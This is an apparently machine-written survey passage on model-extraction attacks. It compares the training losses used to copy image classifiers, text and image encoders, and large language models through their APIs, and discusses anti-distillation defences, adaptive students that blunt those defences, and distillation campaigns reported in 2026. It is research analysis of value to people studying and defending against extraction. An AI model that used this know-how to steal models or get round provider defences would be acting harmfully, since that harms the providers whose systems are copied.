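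*Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) reports that matching gradients helped a small network reproduce a larger one's choice of actions. According to *Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020), the benefit is greatest when data are scarce. Matching every gradient can take a lot of computation, since a ten-class model of CIFAR-10 images has 30,720 derivatives per image, which together form its Jacobian matrix. Sobolev training can instead match the gradient of one random combination of the outputs, but according to *Improved knowledge distillation by utilizing backward pass knowledge in neural networks* (2023), even this can be very computationally demanding for models with large vocabularies.

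The main obstacle for attackers is access to gradients. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*, list seven commercial products from Microsoft, Google, Face++ and Clarifai, all of which return labels with one or a few scores. Estimating every derivative for one CIFAR-10 image by forward differences takes 3,073 queries, so a budget of 50,000 queries is enough for only 16 images. Explanations are seldom a substitute for gradients. Magara and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP, two common explanation methods, rate the importance of each feature but do not supply a gradient. In their experiments, using those ratings to choose which features to change worked no better overall than choosing at random.

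An attacker can approximate gradient matching with extra queries and an ordinary squared loss. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) treats the two as closely related. Let e(x) be the difference between the models' logits for one class, and add random noise ξ with variance σ² to each input value. If both models are linear over the range of the noise, e(x + ξ) equals e(x) + ξ · ∇e(x). Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives

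average of e(x + ξ)² = e(x)² + σ² ‖∇e(x)‖²

The last term is the gradient penalty, so a new loss or added points can produce the same improvement. Random noise may be a poor way to choose those points. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) argues that it is ineffective for high-dimensional data such as images, and instead uses the teacher's gradients to choose the direction in which to perturb each point. Heo and colleagues' results fit this argument, since random noise improved accuracy by only 0.07 points.

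## Loss comparisons for encoders that return vectors

All the victims so far were classifiers. Some services instead offer an encoder, a network that turns an image or a text into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. Customers train their own models on these vectors. *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) points out that an encoder has no decision boundaries, since no feature stands for a class. Boundaries appear only when someone trains a classifier on the vectors, and each of these downstream classifiers has its own.

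### What the losses compare

Let v and s now be the victim's and the replica's vectors for the same input. Squared error adds up (vₖ − sₖ)² over the features, just as the squared logit loss does over the classes. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(v, s), where

cos(v, s) = v · s / (‖v‖ ‖s‖)

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If both vectors have length 1, the squared error is twice the cosine distance, so the two losses train the replica identically apart from the step size.

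A contrastive loss looks at a whole batch of inputs. It pulls the replica's vector for an input towards the victim's vector for that input and pushes it away from the vectors for other inputs. The usual version is InfoNCE:

L(InfoNCE) = −log [exp(cos(vᵢ, sᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vⱼ, sᵢ)/T)]

This is cross-entropy on hard labels, with every input in the batch as a class of its own.

Suppose an encoder returns (3, 1) for a cat photograph and (1, 3) for a fox photograph, and a customer's classifier predicts "cat" when the first feature is larger than the second. The table gives the loss of each of four replicas, averaged over the two photographs.

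| Replica | Cat | Fox | Squared error | Cosine distance | InfoNCE, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Rotated by 90° | (−1, 3) | (−3, 1) | 20 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Average only | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Difference only | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 8 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The rotated replica has the highest loss in every column, but it preserves all the information that a linear classifier can use. The customer's classifier scores each photograph by subtracting the second feature from the first, which gives 2 for the cat and −2 for the fox. On the rotated vectors, adding the two features gives the same scores. The "average only" replica has a much lower loss, although no classifier can distinguish its two vectors.

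Rotation does matter to an attacker who wants to use the replica's vectors alongside the victim's. For example, the customer's original classifier would label both rotated vectors "fox". *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) describes another case, in which the victim encodes graphs so that their vectors match those of a public text encoder. A replica can classify graphs by comparing them with text only if its vectors remain compatible with the text encoder's.

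In the last row, InfoNCE is lowest for a replica that drops what the two vectors have in common and keeps only their difference, rather than for the exact copy. The customer's classifier would still score this replica's vectors correctly. With more inputs in the batch, the optimal vectors are different, but an exact copy generally still isn't optimal.

### Squared error against contrastive losses

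Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) made the broadest comparison of losses in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*. They attacked two encoders trained on unlabelled images with SimCLR, a method that trains an encoder to produce similar vectors for altered versions of the same image. One victim was trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They queried each victim with 9,000 images from the test set of its own dataset. They froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its vectors for each downstream task and measured test accuracy.

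| Loss | CIFAR-10 victim: CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN | SVHN victim: CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim itself | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% | 57.5% | 50.6% | 80.5% |
| Squared error | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% | 51.2% | 46.3% | 80.6% |
| InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 56.3% | 50.4% | 86.2% |
| Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% | 48.4% | 44.6% | 78.6% |
| Wasserstein distance | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 46.4% | 40.1% | 69.4% |
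| Supervised contrastive | 78.5% | 63.1% | 67.1% | 42.3% | 33.9% | 92.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 26.9% | 26.6% | 26.2% | 17.9% | 16.3% | 19.4% |

Soft nearest neighbour, another contrastive loss, was slightly ahead on two of the three tasks for the CIFAR-10 victim but behind both InfoNCE and squared error for the SVHN victim. The supervised contrastive loss also uses true labels. Its highest scores, 78.5% and 92.1%, are not a fair test of the loss because they are on the datasets whose labelled test images served as queries.

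InfoNCE had a clearer advantage over squared error when the victim was a larger encoder trained on ImageNet.

| Queries | Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (victim) | | 90.3% | 71.5% | 94.9% | 79.4% | 91.9% |
| 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | Squared error | 75.7% | 43.9% | 27.3% | 48.7% | 61.7% |
| 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 61.8% | 32.9% | 56.8% | 51.5% | 82.1% |
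| 50,000 from ImageNet | Squared error | 51.0% | 17.2% | 49.5% | 39.7% | 84.7% |
| 50,000 from ImageNet | InfoNCE | 65.2% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| 200,000 from ImageNet | Squared error | 56.1% | 22.6% | 47.8% | 55.4% | 87.6% |
| 200,000 from ImageNet | InfoNCE | 79.0% | 53.4% | 81.2% | 48.3% | 90.5% |

With CIFAR-10 queries, squared error did better on the two tasks whose images most resemble the queries and worse on the other three. Some of the differences must be noise. InfoNCE's accuracy on SVHN fell from 61.5% with 100,000 ImageNet queries to 48.3% with 200,000, then rose to 71.5% with 250,000, and more queries should not have made the replica that much worse.

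Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that squared error tends to be better when queries are few and InfoNCE when they are plentiful. Their best evidence is an attack on a CIFAR-10 victim with SVHN images. On CIFAR-10, squared error scored 43.4% and InfoNCE 38.6% after 1,000 queries, both scored 59.3% after 10,000, and InfoNCE scored 71.8% and squared error 61.6% after 50,000. The rule does not hold for the ImageNet victim, where InfoNCE scored higher on all five tasks even with the smallest set of ImageNet queries.

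### Why different studies favour different losses

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) got good results in *StolenEncoder* without a contrastive loss. They used a few thousand ImageNet images to query victim encoders trained on three datasets, and compared three distances between vectors. The table gives accuracy on a downstream task with 43 kinds of traffic sign.

| Victim's training data | Queries | Cosine distance | L1 distance | Euclidean distance | Victim itself |
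|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 5,250 | 59.1% | 72.8% | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Food101 | 4,545 | 61.3% | 76.6% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 61.1% | 74.5% | 79.4% | 80.7% |

Euclidean distance is the square root of the squared error. L1, the usual choice in data-free extraction, came second by two to five points. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results of cosine distance to the fact that it ignores vector length. A replica trained with it can return vectors of any length, and the length may vary from image to image in ways that cause errors in the downstream classifier.

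The choice of distance mattered less than data augmentation, or training on randomly flipped or recoloured versions of each image. Since the victim returns similar vectors for these versions, Liu and colleagues used its vector for the original image as the target for all of them, which took no extra queries. With 2,500 queries to the CIFAR-10 victim, augmentation raised the replica's accuracy from 51.5% to 79.2%. Without augmentation, the replica was less accurate than an encoder they trained on the same images without querying the victim (71.4%).

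In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argue for a contrastive loss. Their attack, Cont-Steal, extends InfoNCE by also pushing apart the replica's own vectors for different images. Theirs is the only one of the three studies that measures agreement, which they compute between classifiers built on the victim and replica encoders. The next table shows agreement on CIFAR-10 for a victim trained on CIFAR-10.

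| Attack | Queries from CIFAR-10 | Queries from STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no augmentation | 78.5% | 49.9% |
| StolenEncoder (distance with augmentation) | 81.1% | 76.6% |
| InfoNCE | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5% | 82.9% |
| KL | 21.3% | 17.8% |

Plain squared error is far behind with STL-10 queries, but StolenEncoder closes most of the gap with a loss that is also a simple distance. Sha and colleagues say that the InfoNCE attack of Dziedzic and colleagues lacked augmentation, among other things, so the InfoNCE replica here presumably had none. If so, either augmentation or a contrastive loss closes most of the gap on its own, and the two are partly substitutes. The "average only" replica suggests why a contrastive loss might help. A replica can greatly reduce its squared error by learning what all the victim's vectors have in common, but it can reduce InfoNCE only by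 telling images apart.

Cont-Steal's remaining lead of three to six points over StolenEncoder may not come from the loss either. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) points out that StolenEncoder queries the victim once per image, whereas Cont-Steal sends a newly altered version of every image in every training pass, which makes 100 times as many queries over 100 passes. Wu and colleagues instead use the average of the victim's vectors for several altered versions of an image as a fixed target. They report results 1.2% better than Cont-Steal's over seven downstream tasks with 1% of its queries. Their loss combines contrastive, squared-error and cosine terms, so this result doesn't show which of them matters.

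Sha and colleagues also removed one group of the pairs that Cont-Steal pushes apart, which cut agreement from 81.7% to 31.4% with STL-10 queries. They describe these in the text as pairs of the replica's own vectors, but label them in the table as pairs of one replica vector and one victim vector. The table is more plausible, because removing the pairs of replica vectors would leave ordinary InfoNCE, which did well in the comparison above.

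The KL loss failed in both studies. To use it, an attacker must treat the features as logits and apply softmax. Liu and colleagues obtained 9.5% on traffic signs this way, against 79.4% with Euclidean distance. One possible reason is the scale of the features. If all 512 are small, softmax gives each a probability of about 1/512, and for small errors the KL loss is then roughly a thousandth of the squared error. A learning rate that suits squared error would hardly train the replica with the KL loss.

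### Text embeddings

Commercial text encoders, usually called embedding models, power search engines that compare the vector of a question with the vectors of stored documents. Tamber, Xian and Lin (*Can't Hide Behind the API*, 2024) copied one from OpenAI and one from Cohere for under $300, starting from BERT, a public language model. They also compared losses for the Cohere model, using 100,000 queries. The scores are nDCG@10 averaged over six search benchmarks. This metric measures how well a search ranks relevant documents in its first ten results, with a maximum of 100.

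| Loss | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 52.1 |
| Cont-Steal's contrastive loss, T = 0.05 | 47.1 |
| Cont-Steal's contrastive loss, T = 0.01 | 21.2 |
| The victim itself | 59.1 |

Cosine distance did best here, although it did worst in StolenEncoder. This is probably because the companies' vectors and the replicas' vectors all have length 1, so ignoring length loses no information and cosine distance is proportional to squared error. Tamber and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss does worse when the training texts are similar, because it pushes apart vectors that the victim places close together. The low temperature makes this worse, since the most similar texts then dominate the sum in the denominator. However, Tamber and colleagues tried only two temperatures, and a better one might narrow the gap.

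They also used the replica to encode the questions and searched documents that the victim had encoded, a test that a rotated replica would fail. On a wider set of benchmarks, the larger replica of the Cohere model scored 51.9, compared with 52.8 when the victim encoded both. When the replica encoded the documents as well, the score fell to 47.1. The replica's vectors were evidently close enough to the victim's to replace them for questions, though less so for documents.

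Recent papers have mostly chosen a loss without retesting that choice. *CITED* (2026), a study of defences for graph networks, simulates attackers that use squared error on the vectors. *BESA* (2025) addresses how to recover an image encoder's vectors after the provider has perturbed them.

### What downstream accuracy shows about fidelity

Low downstream accuracy is good evidence that a replica differs from its victim. When a replica supports 48% accuracy on a task where the victim supports 95%, it has lost some of the victim's features or mixed them so badly that a linear classifier can't use them. High accuracy is much weaker evidence of fidelity, because the evaluation trains a new classifier for each encoder, and that classifier can compensate for a rotation and many other differences between the two encoders' vectors.

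Several replicas were more accurate than their victims. One StolenEncoder replica reached 73.5% on SVHN, where its victim reached 57.0%. These accuracies alone would allow the two to agree on anywhere from 30.5% to 83.5% of the images. Liu and colleagues suspect that the attacker's ImageNet images were more similar to SVHN than the victim's training images were. The replica's advantage would then come from the queries and be little evidence of how well it copied the victim.

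Dziedzic and colleagues also measured the distance between the replicas' vectors and the victim's on the victim's training images, and compared it with the distance to a model trained independently on the same data.

| Victim | Queries | Independent model | Squared error | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 from CIFAR-10 | 34.1 | 26.6 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 34.1 | 14.6 | 40.0 | 12.8 |
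| ImageNet | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 65.8 | 25.2 | 36.2 | 119.6 |

For the CIFAR-10 victim, the InfoNCE replicas produced vectors further from the victim's than those of a model that had never seen the victim's outputs. Even so, squared error and InfoNCE gave the same downstream accuracy on CIFAR-10, 75.5%, with 9,000 queries. Distance is also not a fair measure of fidelity, because InfoNCE in its usual form ignores vector length and favours vectors that differ from the victim's. This distance matters to an attacker who wants to replace the victim's vectors with the replica's, but not to one who plans to train new classifiers.

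Agreement between downstream classifiers is a better measure, but it too depends on the task and the test images. Sha and colleagues altered STL-10 images to fool a classifier built on a Cont-Steal replica. The altered images reduced the accuracy of the victim's classifier from about 73% to 20.3%. Images altered to fool an unrelated house-number classifier reduced it to 24.6%, so copying the encoder lowered accuracy by only 4.3 more points.

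For search, the equivalent of agreement is the overlap between the documents that two encoders retrieve. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, use this overlap to identify which known embedding model a search service runs. They measure it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents that both models return divided by the number that at least one returns. Two lists of ten with five documents in common have an index of 0.33. They cite Caspari and colleagues, who found that models with similar vectors can still return largely different documents in the top ten. Tamber and colleagues' nDCG scores are based on the relevance of the documents returned, whether or not the victim would have returned the same ones, so they measure the stolen search engine's quality more than its fidelity.

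## Language models: experiments and evidence from deployed systems

A language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly. Its input is the text so far, and its classes are tokens, the words and word fragments in its vocabulary. At each step, it computes a probability for every token, picks one and adds it to the text. The classifier losses apply to each step, but users and attackers care about the whole answer.

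### What replaces the decision boundary

Language models still have something like a decision boundary at each step, since a change in the preceding text can change the most likely token. This boundary is less informative than it is for images, because services often sample the next token from the model's probabilities. If the victim gives its top token a probability of 40% and the replica gives the same token 99%, the two models agree on the top token but will generate different texts when sampled.

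A faithful replica therefore has to reproduce the victim's probabilities for whole answers. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the victim's probability is a product over the steps:

P(y|x) = Πₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Small differences between models add up as they generate text one token at a time. If two models always write their top token and those tokens match 99% of the time, the chance that their first 100 tokens are identical is about 37%. After the first mismatch, each model continues from a different text. The mismatch may be harmless ("big" for "large") or may reverse the answer, so researchers use several measures of fidelity.

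| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | Top tokens along a fixed text | Errors that build up when the replica writes its own text |
| Token-level KL | All token probabilities along a fixed text | The same |
| Final-answer agreement | For example, the number that ends a maths solution | Different reasoning |
| BLEU | Short runs of words that two texts share | The same meaning in other words |
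| Embedding similarity | Vectors that represent two answers | Small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Spread of repeated answers | How much each model's answers vary | Whether the answers themselves match |

### Learning probabilities from sampled text

In sequence-level distillation, the replica learns from answers that the victim has written. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, describe the ideal loss as the cross-entropy between the two models' probabilities for every possible answer. Nobody can add up that many terms, so the usual method draws one answer y from the victim and minimises

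L(text) = −log Q(y|x)

where Q is the replica's probability. This is cross-entropy on hard labels, applied to each token in turn. It needs only text, but its average over the victim's answers is

−Σ P(y|x) log Q(y|x) = KL(P‖Q) − Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x)

with both sums over all possible answers. As with a single sampled label, the last term does not depend on the replica. An attacker who trains on sampled text is therefore minimising the KL divergence from victim to replica, on average, without seeing a single probability.

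Training on sampled text gives noisier gradients than training on the victim's probabilities. Suppose the victim's next token is "fox" with probability 0.6 and "cat" with 0.4, and the replica gives each 0.5. With the probabilities, the gradient for the fox logit is always 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. With sampled text, it is −0.5 when the sampled token is "fox" and +0.5 when it is "cat". The average is still −0.1, but the attacker needs about 100 samples to reduce the typical error in that average to 0.05, half the size of the gradient itself.

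The identity also depends on how the service samples. If it always returns the most likely token, the replica learns to do the same and learns nothing about the alternatives. If the victim writes hidden reasoning before it answers, the identity holds only for the visible answer, so the replica learns which answers follow which prompts but not the reasoning in between.

### Forward and reverse KL

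The KL loss used so far in this comparison of losses is the forward KL, KL(P‖Q). Swapping the two models gives the reverse KL:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y|x) log(Q(y|x) / P(y|x))

Both are zero for a perfect copy. They differ when the replica can't match the victim, most clearly when the victim's answer distribution has two peaks. Suppose a victim is asked to suggest a time for a meeting, and it answers 9 or 4 o'clock with probability 0.49 each and 11 or 2 o'clock with probability 0.01 each. Replica A spreads its answers evenly over the four times. Replica B answers 9 o'clock with probability 0.97 and each of the other times with probability 0.01.

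| | Replica A, spread out | Replica B, one peak |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| Reverse KL | 1.27 | 0.62 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Forward KL weights each answer by the victim's probability, so it heavily penalises B for almost never outputting 4 o'clock. Reverse KL uses the replica's probability instead, so it penalises A for the half of its answers that the victim rarely gives. A replica that cannot form two separate peaks will therefore spread across both of the victim's peaks under forward KL and fit only one under reverse KL.

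The two copies have equal sums of absolute differences from the victim, so neither is simply more faithful. B will probably give a typical victim answer to a single query, but a hundred queries will show that it almost never gives 4 o'clock, one of the victim's answers.

The two directions are also measured on different texts. For a whole answer, each KL is the sum of the token-level KL in that direction at each step, averaged over texts the victim writes for the forward KL and texts the replica writes for the reverse KL. A replica trained only on the victim's texts isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes, a problem known as exposure bias. But computing the reverse KL directly requires the victim's probabilities for text written by the replica, which many services don't offer. Sampling more answers from the victim is a poor substitute, because the replica's exact text will rarely be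 among them.

### Comparing losses that use token probabilities

Two methods made these ideas standard. MiniLLM, which Gu and colleagues published in 2024, minimises the reverse KL so that a small student does not overestimate answers the teacher considers unlikely. Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), from Agarwal and colleagues in the same year, mixes two sources of text:

L(GKD) = (1 − λ) × divergence on fixed texts + λ × divergence on the student's own texts

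The divergence can be the forward KL, the reverse KL or a Jensen–Shannon divergence that interpolates between the two. Both methods need the teacher's token probabilities, which makes them practical for a model's owner but not for most attackers.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared both approaches with sequence-level distillation. They trained students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights from the Qwen and LLaMA families and tested them on 19 tasks. For GKD they set λ to 0.5 and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The table gives t-statistics, each the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance, but a larger value doesn't necessarily mean a larger gain.

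| Method | Needs token probabilities | Maths | Common sense | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | No | 3.7 | 4.3 | −1.7 |
| Reverse KL | Yes | 6.3 | 1.2 | 34.0 |
| GKD | Yes | 5.1 | 3.0 | 25.7 |

On average, the three methods did not differ significantly in maths or common sense, although they did on two of the six maths tests. They differed very clearly on instruction following, where both methods that used probabilities beat ordinary fine-tuning but training on the teacher's text did not.

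One plausible reason is that a maths problem has one right answer, while an instruction such as "write a short poem" has many good ones, and a single sample gives little information about the others. But GKD differs from sequence-level distillation in its divergence, its access to probabilities and its training on the student's own text, and the experiment doesn't show which of these helped. The scores also measure how well the students did the tasks, not how closely they followed the teacher.

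Temperature seemed to matter more than it did for image classifiers. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student learned from a 3-billion-parameter teacher, its maths accuracy rose from 65.1% at T = 1 to 66.9% at T = 2. At T = 5, a 0.5-billion-parameter student reached only 8.3%, down from about 56%. Kim and colleagues' image students, by contrast, kept improving as the temperature rose to infinity.

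The size of the vocabulary could explain such a collapse. Suppose the top logit leads all the others by 20. At T = 5, the top class still has a probability of 36% if there are 100 classes, but only 0.05% if there are 100,000 tokens, so nearly all the loss comes from tokens that nobody would write. The collapse could also come from how the test answers were generated. Ramesh and colleagues list the same temperatures among their settings for generating those answers, and a model that samples at T = 5 will write nonsense however well it has learned.

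### Alternatives that use text alone

Attackers who can't see the victim's output probabilities can still change the loss. In 2024, Zi Liang and colleagues introduced LoRD (locality reinforced distillation). The replica generates candidate answers to each query, and training makes the candidate that fits better with the victim's answer more likely. They argue that because developers finish training commercial models with reinforcement learning on human preferences, a loss of a similar form should suit extraction better than cross-entropy. They report that LoRD needs fewer queries than ordinary training on the victim's answers.

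The argument for LoRD can only concern how quickly the replica learns. Cross-entropy on text sampled from the victim is lowest when the replica's probabilities match the victim's, however the developer trained the victim, so LoRD would offer no improvement with unlimited queries and a large enough replica. A loss that makes better use of each answer could help a lot when the replica learns from only a few dozen or a few hundred queries.

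*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Tianzhu Ye, Li Dong and colleagues, 2025) also trains the student on its own text, but does so with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's. The student is trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that score highly, while the discriminator continues to train on the student's latest answers.

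This turns out to be a way of estimating the reverse KL. A perfect discriminator of this kind would give each answer the score

log(P(y|x) / Q(y|x)) + a constant

and the average of the first term over the student's answers is exactly −KL(Q‖P). For replica A in the meeting example, "9 o'clock" would score 0.67 and "11 o'clock" −3.2, apart from the constant, so training would move A away from the times the victim avoids. Nobody has to see P for this to work. A real discriminator is imperfect, however, and may reward superficial signs of the teacher's style, such as its favourite headings.

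Ye and colleagues found that the method consistently beat sequence-level distillation. Their student, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, scored comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation of chat answers. The evaluation measures quality, so a student could match the teacher's score by writing equally good but different answers.

| Method | What it aims at | Who writes the training text | Needs token probabilities |
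|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level | Forward KL | Victim | No |
| MiniLLM | Reverse KL | Mostly the replica | Yes |
| GKD | A chosen divergence | Both | Yes |
| LoRD | Preference for victim-like answers | Both | No |
| Black-box on-policy | Roughly the reverse KL | Replica, with the victim's answers for comparison | No |

An attacker can therefore use losses other than forward KL even without the target model's probabilities. The attacker has to do so indirectly, though, and a badly trained discriminator or a misleading preference adds errors that a direct calculation would avoid.

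### Better students are not always closer copies

Ramesh and colleagues also measured fidelity. For maths and common sense, they counted how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and for written reasoning they used BLEU. Distillation produced higher BLEU similarity than ordinary fine-tuning did. But the students that performed best were not those that agreed most with their teachers.

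| | Correlation with student performance |
|---|---|
| Final-answer agreement, six maths tasks | −0.63 to −0.09 |
| Final-answer agreement, eight common-sense tasks | −0.32 to 0.21 |
| BLEU, six maths tasks | −0.25 to 0.01 |
| BLEU, five instruction tasks | −0.13 to 0.30 |

These are rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and most are too weak to distinguish from zero. The main exception is the correlation of −0.63 on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that effective students depart from the teacher's answers.

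That is doubtful for an easy task, because a student's agreement with its teacher can differ from its accuracy by at most the teacher's error rate. Some students agreed with the largest Qwen teacher on 94.5% of MultiArith problems, so the correlation may be based on differences of a few percentage points.

The meaning of "performance" is also unclear here. A similar table on model size is captioned as student performance but described in the text as improvement from distillation. If "performance" means improvement in the agreement table too, the negative values have a simple explanation. A student that was already good agrees with an accurate teacher and has little left to gain.

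The BLEU result is more convincing, because two correct solutions can share very few phrases. It suggests that students often learn to reach the teacher's answers by different steps. This hardly matters to an attacker, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict how the victim will handle an unusual problem.

The details of the teacher's output still matter. When Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's logits, a small amount lowered one student's maths performance by 3.6%, while a large amount reduced another student's score from 55.9% to 5.9%. A teacher that had not been trained on the task could lower a student's performance by up to 40%, as one would expect if the student were copying the teacher's weaknesses.

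Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that researchers too often treat equal task scores as proof that a student has kept the teacher's abilities. Two models with equal scores can still assign different probabilities, fail on different inputs or decline to answer in different situations. Wang cites a study of code models in which up to 62% of the student's behaviour differed from the teacher's in ways that accuracy tests missed.

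### What happens to uncertainty

An extracted model can give the victim's most common answer to every question and still be far too confident in it. Cui and Pei tested this with GPT-2 as the teacher and the smaller DistilGPT2 as the student. They trained ten students on biomedical questions, using one sampled answer per question, and the students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's.

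They attribute this to the single answer, since a student that sees only one of several possible answers learns that one, not the full distribution. This is consistent with the identity for sampled text, which concerns an average over many samples. On one question with one recorded answer, the loss is lowest when the student gives that answer a probability of 1. The student learns the right proportions only if the training set contains several answers to the same question, or many questions similar enough for it to learn from them jointly.

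A second experiment gave a different result. Cui and Pei trained 20 students from identical initial weights on identical teacher answers, then drew 20 answers from each model. The students' answers varied negligibly more than the teacher's. The two findings are hard to reconcile because both sets of students learned from answers the teacher had already written. Training on sampled text therefore risks overconfidence but does not always cause it.

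More answers per question brought the students closer to the teacher. Cui and Pei split each model's errors into parts and measured how closely the student's noise matched the teacher's, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Answers per question | Similarity to correct answers | Match between student's and teacher's noise (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.353 | 0.138 |

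Even the best of these scores is low, and a directly fine-tuned model scored 0.151. As with image classifiers, some of the resemblance evidently doesn't come from copying. Collecting five answers per question also requires five times as many queries, which an attacker could instead use on new questions.

Small random changes to a student's initial weights also made it less similar to the teacher and increased the differences between students. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is much smaller than modern models, so the size of these effects in them is unknown.

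### Defences and students that adapt

Providers can try to make their text less useful for training. Researchers usually test such defences against a student that learns from all the text equally. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Distillation Game* that a real attacker would adapt, and they model this as a game. The provider alters the victim's answers to harm the student's training as much as it can without moving too far from the original model, and the student then chooses which answers to weight most.

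The adaptive student changes only the loss and requires no additional queries to the victim model. It still uses cross-entropy on text, but it multiplies each example's term by a weight, which is larger when learning from that example would also reduce the student's errors on a separate validation set.

They tested two defences. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, steers the victim away from tokens that would help a student learn. Product-of-Experts (PoE), their own cheaper method, mixes the victim's probabilities P with those of a small stand-in student S:

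released probability ∝ P^(1−γ) × S^γ

With γ set to 0.65, the value used for maths word problems (GSM8K), a token's probability falls from the victim's 90% to 68% if the stand-in gives equal probability to that token and one other. The next table shows the results on these problems for a victim with 7 billion weights and a student with 3 billion.

| Defence | Victim's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
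|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| ADS | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| PoE | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

ADS lowers the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only about 5, roughly as much as it lowers the victim's own. On a harder set of maths problems, both defences held the ordinary student to 9% and the adaptive one to 13%, compared with 15% without a defence, though these results were noisier. Since real attackers could do more than reweight text they already have, Allouah and colleagues regard the adaptive figures as a lower limit on how much leaks.

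The first row matters as much as the others for choosing a loss, because reweighting gained 18 points when the text contained deliberate damage and nothing when it didn't. The better loss helped because it could correct a specific fault in the data. Similarly, L1 needed centred logits, and the clamping loss helped most when counterfactuals came from only one side.

The experiment measures accuracy, and fidelity might rank the students differently. One of the low-value answers that Allouah and colleagues print breaks off into a single word repeated over and over. An ordinary student learns to reproduce such text, which is part of the defended victim's actual output, while the adaptive student learns to ignore it. The adaptive student is more accurate at mathematics but may well be a less faithful copy of the model that the provider released.

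### The campaigns that companies and agencies reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of training on answers from its Claude models. It reported over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, with more than 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek's total is about ten times the size of the training sets in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, which had 10,000 to 15,000 examples.

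OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on September 30. It describes an effort, first seen in early July, to obtain the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the effort involved over 15,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

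The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory on September 8. It named six companies: Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three that Anthropic had named. According to MeriTalk, the agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of the firms' model development. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies also stressed that distillation itself is a legitimate technique.

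These figures measure only how much text the companies obtained. Anthropic doesn't report what training loss they used or how closely their models resemble the victims. It lists three uses for the answers: training on them directly, creating tasks for reinforcement learning, and grading. Only the first resembles the extraction methods discussed so far, and cross-entropy on text would be the obvious loss for it. When Claude serves as a grader, the other model learns to write answers that Claude rates highly, which may differ from the answers Claude would write.

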